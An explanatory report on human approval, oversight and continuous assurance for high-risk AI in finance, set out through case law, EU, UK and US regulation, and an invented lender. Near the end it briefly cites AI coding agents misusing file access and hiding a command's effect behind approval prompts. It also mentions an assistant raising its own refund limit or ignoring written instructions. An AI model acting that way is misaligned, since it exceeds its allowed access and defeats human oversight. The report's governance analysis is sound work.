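# Human approval and continuous assurance for high-risk uses of AI

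## High-risk uses, human approval and assurance

Human approval means that a person must agree before an AI system's output takes effect. Organisations use it, along with repeated checks on the running system, where a mistake could cost someone a loan, a refund or their savings. Banks required a second person to sign for large loans, and tested their statistical models, long before they introduced chatbots.

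The need for human approval and assurance has grown because firms have moved AI closer to their customers. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and found them going beyond internal productivity tools, with many already trying out or introducing AI for loan applications, claims triage and customer conversations. Most accepted that existing risk rules applied to these systems, but few had put that into practice. APRA's minimum expectations now include human involvement in high-risk decisions.

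### What makes a use high-risk

An employee who gets a poor draft email from a chatbot loses a few minutes. The employee chose the tool, reads the draft before anyone else does and can throw it away. A customer who receives a false promise from a company's chatbot has none of those protections.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a well-documented example. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page the reply linked to, excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew, and applied for the refund within a week of the first purchase, but the airline refused. In February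 2024 the tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The sum was small, but the case has most of the features that separate a high-risk mistake from a bad draft. Moffatt had no say in the airline's choice of tool and no reason to distrust it; the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt would not have taken the last-minute flights at full price, and nobody could undo them afterwards. Other errors are even harder to repair. By the time a lender admits that it wrongly refused a mortgage, the house may have gone to another buyer, and an investor who sold on bad advice may have to pay more to buy back in.

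A chatbot that misstates the refund policy can also repeat the error to every customer who asks, at any hour, until somebody notices, whereas a clerk who misremembers the policy misleads only the customers who happen to reach that clerk.

A high-risk use, in the general sense, is a use of AI that can seriously affect a person's money, rights, opportunities or private data. Statutes define the term more narrowly or differently, so a use can be high-risk in this sense without falling under any of them. Uses with higher stakes should get more human effort. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, likewise calls for formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and accepts that lighter methods may be enough elsewhere, in its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026).

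### The example lender

The example lender is an invented firm, and its figures are invented too. It runs three AI systems:

- A customer assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month and can grant small refunds.
- A loan model scores 10,000 applications a month and recommends declining 3,000 of them.
- A drafting tool writes investment recommendations for human advisers, who deal with the clients.

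At these volumes, even a low error rate affects many people. If 1% of the assistant's conversations contained a false statement about money, it would misinform 200 customers a month. If 2% of the recommended refusals were mistakes and nobody caught them, the lender would wrongly turn away 60 applicants a month, or 720 a year. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, and neither would look alarming in a test report.

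The loan model is clearly a high-risk use. So is the drafting tool, because a client may move their savings based on a recommendation that began as its draft. The customer assistant is harder to classify. Wrongly refusing to refund a small fee is a nuisance, but the same assistant might give a customer in arrears the wrong date for their next payment, causing them to default. It makes more sense to classify such a system by the worst harm it could plausibly cause than by its typical conversation.

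### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight covers all the ways in which people watch, correct, override or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter working definition, which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines oversight as deliberate monitoring of a system, with intervention when necessary, by people who have been assigned and trained to do it. The paper judges oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the fact that a firm has appointed a reviewer is little evidence that its oversight is effective.

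The main forms differ in when the person acts.

**Human approval**, also called human-in-the-loop review, requires a person to approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. At the example lender, a loan officer must read and agree to each recommended refusal before the letter goes out. If the officer is away, the applicant waits. With 3,000 recommended refusals a month, this dependence on the officer is a considerable drawback.

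**Human supervision**, also called human-on-the-loop, lets the system act by itself while a person watches and can step in. The lender's assistant grants refunds on its own. A service manager follows the running total, reads some of the conversations and can switch off the refund function. The manager has little chance of preventing the first wrong refund but may well prevent later ones.

**Review after a complaint** begins only when the affected person objects, as Moffatt did. In February 2023, nearly three months after the flights and three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Complaints help because customers know facts about their own lives that no reviewer has. But they reveal only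 the errors that people notice and have the energy to contest. For example, an applicant who never learns that the loan model used the wrong income figure will not complain about it.

An organisation can combine all of these, and usually should for a high-risk use. They are not interchangeable, because the choice between them affects whether a decision counts as automated. An automated decision is one that an organisation makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer understands the output, considers the case and has the power to change the result before it applies. The service manager who watches the refund total does none of this for any particular customer. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's digest of the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025),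 lists as a myth the belief that human supervision stops a decision from being automated.

Another myth on the list is that systems reliably hand control to a person in unusual situations. Most cannot detect when they have reached their limits well enough to do so. This matters for a common way to reduce review work, in which loan officers see only the applications that the model marks as doubtful. A lender that does this would miss every mistake that the model scored with high confidence.

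Human approval can also be empty. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job well. Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which four groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was small and concerned grading rather than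 lending, but a loan officer with a long queue also has little time for each application.

Other problems show up only across many cases. A loan officer who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice that the model has begun to refuse more self-employed applicants than it did last year. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results in bulk and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. At the lender, these jobs would go to a loan officer, a data analyst and a compliance officer respectively, and the loan officer needs a way to report odd patterns to the analyst.

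### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. The example lender is the deployer of all three of its systems, whoever built them, just as Air Canada was the deployer of its chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but financial regulators have taken a similar position. Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines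 for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

A deployer may be responsible for a system whose workings it cannot inspect. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US central bank issued jointly with two other bank regulators, acknowledges that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or methodology. The regulators still consider it an important part of managing the risk to validate the bought model, which means assessing whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. APRA found that contracts contained few specific terms on audit rights, model updates or incident reporting. Without such terms, the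 example lender might first learn of a change to its assistant from customers' complaints. APRA also found that some firms relied heavily on a single provider for several uses.

### One-off approval and continuous assurance

A one-off approval is a decision to allow the use of a system, based on evidence from one moment. That evidence usually comes from tests before launch, so it describes the system, customers and market as they were then.

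Continuous assurance means repeatedly collecting and judging evidence that a live system still meets the conditions of its approval. For the lender's loan model, this could include checking each month whether borrowers are repaying at the rate the original tests predicted.

APRA observed that many firms rely on point-in-time and sample-based assurance methods, which it considers ill suited to models that adapt and degrade. It found continuous validation or monitoring at few of the firms it examined.

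### Who owns the risk, who challenges it and who checks

Large organisations, especially financial firms, usually divide this work using the three lines model. The business team that uses a system owns the risk, a separate risk function challenges the team's judgement, and internal audit checks both. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a risk-software vendor's commentary, traces the model to at least 2003, when Britain's financial regulator noted that many firms already had "three lines of defence".

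In July 2026, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) added a new version of the Three Lines Model to its official pronouncements, the *Statements of Position*, leaving the core structure unchanged. Mims (2026) summarises the roles in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Managers and operational staff own and manage risk through daily activities and controls, specialist risk functions provide expertise, monitoring and challenge, and internal audit gives independent assurance without taking over management's decisions. The Chartered IIA, the British institute, states explicitly that internal audit's work also covers the effectiveness of the other two groups.

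At the example lender, the head of lending is responsible for the risk of the loan model. This includes deciding how to use the scores, finding enough loan officers to review the refusals and being accountable for the result. The risk function checks whether the model is good enough and whether the review works, and it should be able to force a change. Internal audit checks a sample of refusals for proof that an officer really considered each one. It also checks what happened after the risk function's last objection.

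The loan officers who approve refusals work for the head of lending, so their review is one of the business team's own controls and not an independent challenge, however conscientious they are. US regulators call independent challenge "effective challenge". Under the Federal Reserve guidance, the people who carry it out need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. A junior analyst whose memos the head of lending can ignore would lack that standing. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. It would therefore cover a conventional statistical loan model but not a customer assistant built on a language model, although the regulators still expect a bank's own risk practices to determine the controls for such tools.

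The people meant to provide this challenge may not be equipped for it. APRA found that many risk and internal audit functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, especially automated decisions and AI agents, and that their checks often came after the system was already in use. The two functions can also overlap. Protecht objects that the IIA's July 2026 papers allow internal auditors to do a good deal of work that risk departments commonly do, and that the proposed safeguards do not resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work. If the lender's auditors helped to design the loan officers' review, someone else would have to judge whether it works.

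## Which uses the law covers and what human review it requires

Laws on AI and automated decisions cover less than the general idea of a high-risk use, and they differ on what human review achieves. In the UK and California, a proper review before a decision takes effect exempts that decision from the rules on automated decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, and adding reviewers does not change a system's classification. Colorado gives people a right to ask for human review after a refusal. A lender that used its British review process in a Colorado branch could therefore comply with UK law but not with Colorado's.

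The laws also take effect on different dates. As of early December 2026, data protection law in the EU and the UK already restricted automated decisions. The California and Colorado rules were due to apply from 1 January 2027, and the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, classes two groups of systems as high-risk. The first group consists of regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components. The second consists of systems that serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The credit entry covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals, but only in life and health insurance, so a motor insurer's pricing model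 is not on the list. The employment entry is broader and includes targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as well as promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and the allocation of tasks according to behaviour or personal traits.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, set out how the Commission interprets this test. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the provider must assess the intended use before putting the system on the market, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A deployer that changes the purpose cannot rely on the provider's label. Under Article 25 of the Act, a firm that turns a general chatbot into a credit-assessment tool takes on the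 provider's duties for it.

Article 6(3) contains an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions. It is open to a system that:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
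- does preparatory work for an assessment

A tool that sorts incoming loan documents by type could qualify for the exception. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation, so a loan model almost certainly would not qualify. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons before it markets the system.

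Under the Commission's draft guidelines, Arthur Cox reports, human involvement has no effect on a system's classification because it cannot change the purpose or field in which the system is meant to operate. A model that assists a loan officer is therefore classified the same way even if the officer makes the final decision. A firm also cannot avoid the classification by dividing the work between several tools. If their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would treat the whole arrangement, including linked AI agents, as one system.

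These guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026, as far as public sources show. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor. The final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading. A provider that classifies its system differently would need good reasons on file.

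Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can do this through features of the system, measures it specifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.

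Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If a lender's officers can only send objections to a manager who never acts on them, the lender has not given them authority, even if the provider designed the override button well.

Neither article requires a person to approve every output. Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It sets a fixed approval rule only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, though exceptions may apply for policing and border control. The AI Act leaves open whether a loan officer must approve each refusal a model recommends or may supervise the system and step in. The EU's data protection law does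 more to settle that question.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments now included in the Act's consolidated text, postponed them. Arthur Cox and Addleshaw Goddard both give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

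Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation has no list of risky systems, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

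An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. Meaningful human review before the decision takes it outside Article 22, while review afterwards is a safeguard for the person affected.

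The Court of Justice widened the article's reach in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay, and a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. In this case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The court was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender might be unable to explain the score and the agency, which could explain it, would otherwise have no duty to.

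The judgment matters to anyone who relies on a purchased score. The court focused on how much the score determines the outcome in practice, and a bank employee's presence at the end of the process does not settle that. The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. It gave no percentage that would separate a lender that refuses 60% of low scorers after reading their files from one that refuses nearly all of them.

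Two decisions about Uber concern the quality of human involvement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

The Dutch data protection authority went further on 17 August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, in cooperation with the French regulator (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The case began with a complaint filed in 2020 by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), the software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings, temporarily blocked accounts when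 it flagged possible fraud, and permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that Uber broke the rules both by making these automated decisions and by failing to tell drivers about them. Uber is appealing. It calls the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

The fine is a regulator's decision, and a court may still reduce or overturn it. Hennis, who writes for a training firm, draws the lesson that the GDPR places the duty on the organisation that decides about the person, whoever built the software. That lesson does not depend on the size of the fine. A supplier can document and test a model, but it cannot provide the employee who considers a particular driver's case.

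### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted on the law blog Inside Privacy).

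The new articles apply when an organisation makes a decision about a person that has a legal or similarly significant effect, without meaningful human involvement. Organisations may automate these decisions more freely than before, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains how the regulator interprets the articles. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO does not appear to have published a final version.

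Under the ICO's test, human involvement is meaningful if a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied. The person needs the authority, discretion and competence to change the result. Applying the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not meet the test.

#### The recruitment findings

The ICO applied this test to employers that use automated recruitment tools. It spoke to 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most thought their tools merely supported decisions, since hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected by hand who would go forward. But the evidence indicated that employers were in practice making solely automated decisions, because managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the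 scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

In one case study, a recruitment tool gives each candidate an overall score of red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager was told in training to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, and that these are solely automated decisions under the law.

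The manager in this case had access to the answers, relevant training and, apparently, the power to choose differently. The decision was still automated because the manager did not actually consider the candidate. Within a single recruitment round, a green candidate whose answers the manager weighs up receives a human decision, while a red candidate, who most needs the review, receives an automated one.

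The ICO gives a contrasting example of a tool that ranks candidates on their interview answers. The recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and responses, weighs the tool's recommendations against other material such as CVs, and then decides on each person. This is meaningful involvement, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Human work on designing the scoring does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular candidate.

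Employers can either arrange meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or automate decisions and provide the safeguards. They cannot automate the rejections and treat the whole process as human because a manager read the best applications. Thirty employers are not a representative sample, so the findings do not establish how common this error is. However, the ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

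#### Can a button press escape the rules?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a US advocacy group, objected to the ICO's draft guidance in June. It fears that limiting the rules to decisions without meaningful human involvement leaves "a massive loophole", because a person could press a button while the system makes every decision that matters.

The case of the red candidates matches EPIC's objection almost exactly. A manager pressed the button to reject them, and the ICO still classed the rejections as solely automated. On the ICO's reading, then, a firm cannot avoid the rule by having an employee click "reject", so EPIC's objection misdescribes it.

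This criticism applies more strongly to enforcement. Most of the 30 employers believed the rules did not cover them, so they had no reason to offer the safeguards. Candidates who think a manager considered their application have little reason to ask for those safeguards. The ICO discovered the problem by examining how managers worked, which it cannot do at every firm.

It is harder to judge a manager who opens every red application, spends a minute on it and agrees with the score each time. The scores may be good, or the manager may have stopped thinking. The ICO's test depends on which explanation is right, but a log of approvals would look the same either way, so an employer would need better evidence.

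### California

California's final regulations on automated decision-making technology, issued under the California Consumer Privacy Act, require businesses to comply from 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists these as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information.

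The decisions covered are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Insurance is not among them. The technology must replace human decision-making or substantially replace it, which means that the business uses the output to make the decision without human involvement. Human involvement has a three-part test. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output
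2. review and analyse the output, together with any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

All three parts are required. An experienced underwriter who can overturn a score but looks only at the score fails the second part, and a trainee who reads the whole file carefully but has to follow the score fails the third.

Critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that this would let companies avoid the rules with minimal human involvement. They asked it to require explicitly that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency declined, replying in *FSOR Appendix B*, a collection of responses to public comments, that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. It added that a business cannot certify itself out of the rules. Industry groups objected that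 nobody could review all "relevant" information, and the agency replied that the reviewer need not review all of it.

This makes the Californian test stricter than its short wording suggests, at least if the agency enforces it as described. A reviewer with 15 seconds per file would struggle to analyse the output and other relevant information. But the agency set no minimum time or measure of quality, so a business has to decide for itself how much analysis is enough, and it may require too little.

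In California, a business that uses covered technology must give people notice beforehand and explain on request how it used the technology. It must also let them opt out of the automated process, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this last requirement. None of these rules apply if a person properly reviews the case before the decision.

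### Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The 2024 Act would have required deployers to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems, and would have imposed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists these among the protections that lawmakers removed. The remaining provisions mostly cover notices and individual rights.

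The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "consequential decisions" about education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It also covers decisions that set a price or other term bad enough to limit someone's access. Insurers that follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms count as complying with the Act, and most healthcare bodies are exempt. Unlike California, Colorado has no size threshold.

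A technology is covered if it materially influences such a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The main difference from the UK and California is that the technology need not replace a human decision-maker. Even if a loan officer studies a file for an hour before refusing a loan, the model is covered if its score materially influenced the refusal.

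If the result is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it, and to tell the person about their rights. One is the right to correct inaccurate personal data. Another is an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that the Act does not define. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must:

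- consider relevant, available primary evidence
- have training in conducting the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of input and the main factors behind it

For a loan, primary evidence would presumably include payslips and bank statements, so rereading the model's summary would not be enough. Colorado's definition is unusual because it explicitly bans defaulting to the output, while the Californian and British tests only imply something similar.

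Colorado's Attorney General must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* records that the first draft was filed on 11 August 2026, with a hearing set for 26 October. The office issued a revised interim draft on 6 October. No final version appears to have been published by early December.

The August text, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes examples for lenders. A bank that sends a customer's credit card debt to collections based on an automated prediction must explain that decision. A creditor that refuses a personal loan and sends the notice required by federal credit law does not have to send a second notice if the federal one also includes the information Colorado requires about the technology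 and the applicant's rights. If a lender sends no federal notice, as in the collections example, the Colorado notice must also describe any human reviewer's role.

Under the October draft, the department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Business groups dislike this approach. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool. It argues that the rule therefore penalises accuracy and removes an incentive for human review.

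The objection is partly right, because a good model and a good officer will agree most of the time, and the presumption would apply to every such case. But Crenshaw acknowledges that a deployer can rebut it, for example with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The draft therefore puts the burden of proof on the firm, which holds the records. The British recruitment findings support this approach, since most of those employers sincerely believed that a human review was taking place, but the evidence did not support that belief.

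The Chamber also considers the draft's rule on human review more prescriptive than the statute and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The department has offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules at the October hearing.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. Until 2030, a firm will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if it can be corrected. A lawsuit could also delay enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 Act in federal court. The court ordered the Attorney General not to enforce that Act or any replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The new Act removed many of the disputed provisions, which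 may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance date.

### The example lender's three systems

The table assumes that the lender does business in all four places and uses each system as described earlier, with loan officers reviewing the recommended refusals.

| | Loan model | Customer assistant | Investment drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
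| EU AI Act | High-risk, whatever the officers do | Not on the high-risk list | Not on the high-risk list |
| EU and UK rules on automated decisions | Apply to each refusal without meaningful review | Unlikely to apply to small refunds | Unlikely to apply while an adviser and the client decide |
| California | Applies unless the officer passes the three-part test | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |
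| Colorado | Probably applies even with careful review | Excluded if the lender meets two conditions | Probably outside, under the August draft |

**The loan model** is on the AI Act's list because it evaluates creditworthiness, and the Article 6(3) exception does not apply because the model profiles applicants. From 2 December 2027 the lender will need competent officers with real authority over it. The rules on automated decisions apply to each decision separately. Suppose officers properly consider 2,400 of the month's 3,000 recommended refusals and accept the other 600 without properly considering them. In the UK those 600 would be automated decisions, and the lender would have to give those applicants the safeguards even if its policy required a full review of every file.

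If the lender approves the other 7,000 applications without review, those are also automated decisions with legal effects, because they create loan contracts. Applicants who get a loan will seldom complain, but they might if the model gave them a much higher interest rate.

In California, the lender should first check whether the regulations apply to its data. The state's privacy act exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. This exemption covers much of what a US lender collects from loan applicants. Where the regulations do apply, they don't cover a refusal if an officer reads the score, the application and the bank statements and can approve the loan.

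The same officer's review would not take it outside the Colorado Act so easily. The model recommended the refusal and the officer agreed, so the October draft would presume material influence. The lender would do better to plan for notices and requests than to contest the presumption in each case. If all refused applicants were in Colorado and 5% asked for a review, the lender would have 150 more reviews a month. Applicants still have the right to ask after the first officer has approved a refusal, and it would be sensible to give the request to somebody else.

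**The customer assistant** usually falls outside the AI Act's high-risk list, because the list is defined by purpose and does not include answering questions or refunding small fees. Air Canada's chatbot would not have been covered either. Jake Moffatt won his case against the airline with an ordinary claim of negligent misrepresentation, which did not require an AI statute.

Rules on automated decisions also do little about bad information, however serious the consequences. An assistant that gives a customer in arrears the wrong payment date has not made a decision about them. Refusing to refund a small fee is a decision, but it is unlikely to have a similarly significant effect. The lender should be more careful with refunds that customers are legally entitled to.

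Colorado's Act excludes conversational tools that give information, answer questions or make recommendations only if the tool is not intended, configured or marketed for use in consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. A lender without that policy would lose this exclusion, but the Act separately excludes customer service triage and other routine business as too minor to cover.

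New functions can change all of these answers. If the lender lets the assistant ask callers about their income and tell them whether they qualify for a loan, the assistant becomes a credit-assessment tool under the AI Act. If the lender lets it refuse instalment plans to people in arrears, the assistant is making decisions about what Colorado's August draft defines as a financial service. The team making either change might see it as a modest software update.

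The legal categories fit the risk least well for **the investment drafting tool**. A client could lose savings because of a bad recommendation, yet investment advice is not on the AI Act's list. Colorado's August draft also leaves it out, defining a financial or lending service as credit, payments, deposit accounts, cheque cashing and instalment plans. The state's exemption for tools that draft material for human review is a weaker argument for excluding the tool, since it concerns administrative processing. The adviser decides what to recommend and the client decides whether to follow it, so it is hard to find a solely automated decision under the data protection rules unless the lender begins to trade on the client's behalf.

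The lender still has duties to these clients under the ordinary law on financial advice, including duties about whether a recommendation suits them. But the AI and automated-decision laws contain almost no instructions on how an adviser should review a draft, so the lender will have to set that standard itself.

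## Designing the approval step

The law requires competent people to oversee the example lender's loan model, but lets the lender decide which actions need a person's agreement and how that person should work. In a non-binding guide to human oversight under the AI Act, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), says that the deployer chooses how much autonomy a system has in its own business, and the provider builds the technical means to control it.

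### Ranking the actions

The lender should rank individual actions, because a single system can perform both trivial and dangerous ones. Its customer assistant quotes opening hours, grants refunds and tells people in arrears when to pay. For each action, the lender needs to know:

- how bad the worst plausible harm is
- whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly
- how many people one mistake can reach
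- what data the action reads, changes or discloses

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks themselves using software tools) only by impact and reversibility. The number of people an action affects deserves a separate question, because a wrong letter to one borrower looks the same on a reviewer's screen as a wrong letter to every borrower in arrears. Whether the action discloses data also deserves its own question, because nobody can take back a disclosure, even if it has done no visible harm yet.

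The most serious answer should set the rank. If the lender added up points instead, a low score for reach could cancel out a high score for permanence, and a mistake that ruins one person would look moderate.

| Action | Main concern | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant quotes opening hours | A wasted trip | Sampled review |
| Assistant refunds a small fee | Many wrong refunds before anyone notices | Supervision, with spending limits |
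| Assistant raises its own refund limit | Every later mistake can cost more | Block |
| Loan model recommends a refusal | The applicant may lose a home for good | Approval |
| Any system sends a customer's file to another firm | Permanent disclosure | Approval |
| Drafting tool's recommendation goes to a client | Loss of savings | Approval by a qualified adviser |

The name of an action may not show what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing their access to people's files. Approval prompts typically showed the agent's proposed command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. At the lender, an action called "update customer record" might correct a spelling or change the bank account that receives refunds. The lender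 should treat these as two actions with different ranks.

### Choosing a control

Huang and Zhou propose a gate that checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of harmless ones, and sends everything else to a person. This is useful because actions that nobody thought to classify get human review by default. The lists need upkeep, though. If they are too coarse, they hold up safe actions, and if they are too detailed, they take a lot of work to maintain.

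Blocking suits actions that could cause severe harm and that the assistant does not need to perform. It takes no reviewer time, although staff must then do any such work themselves. The lender should enforce the block in software that the assistant cannot change, because the assistant may not follow a written instruction. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German technical association, likewise says that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override.

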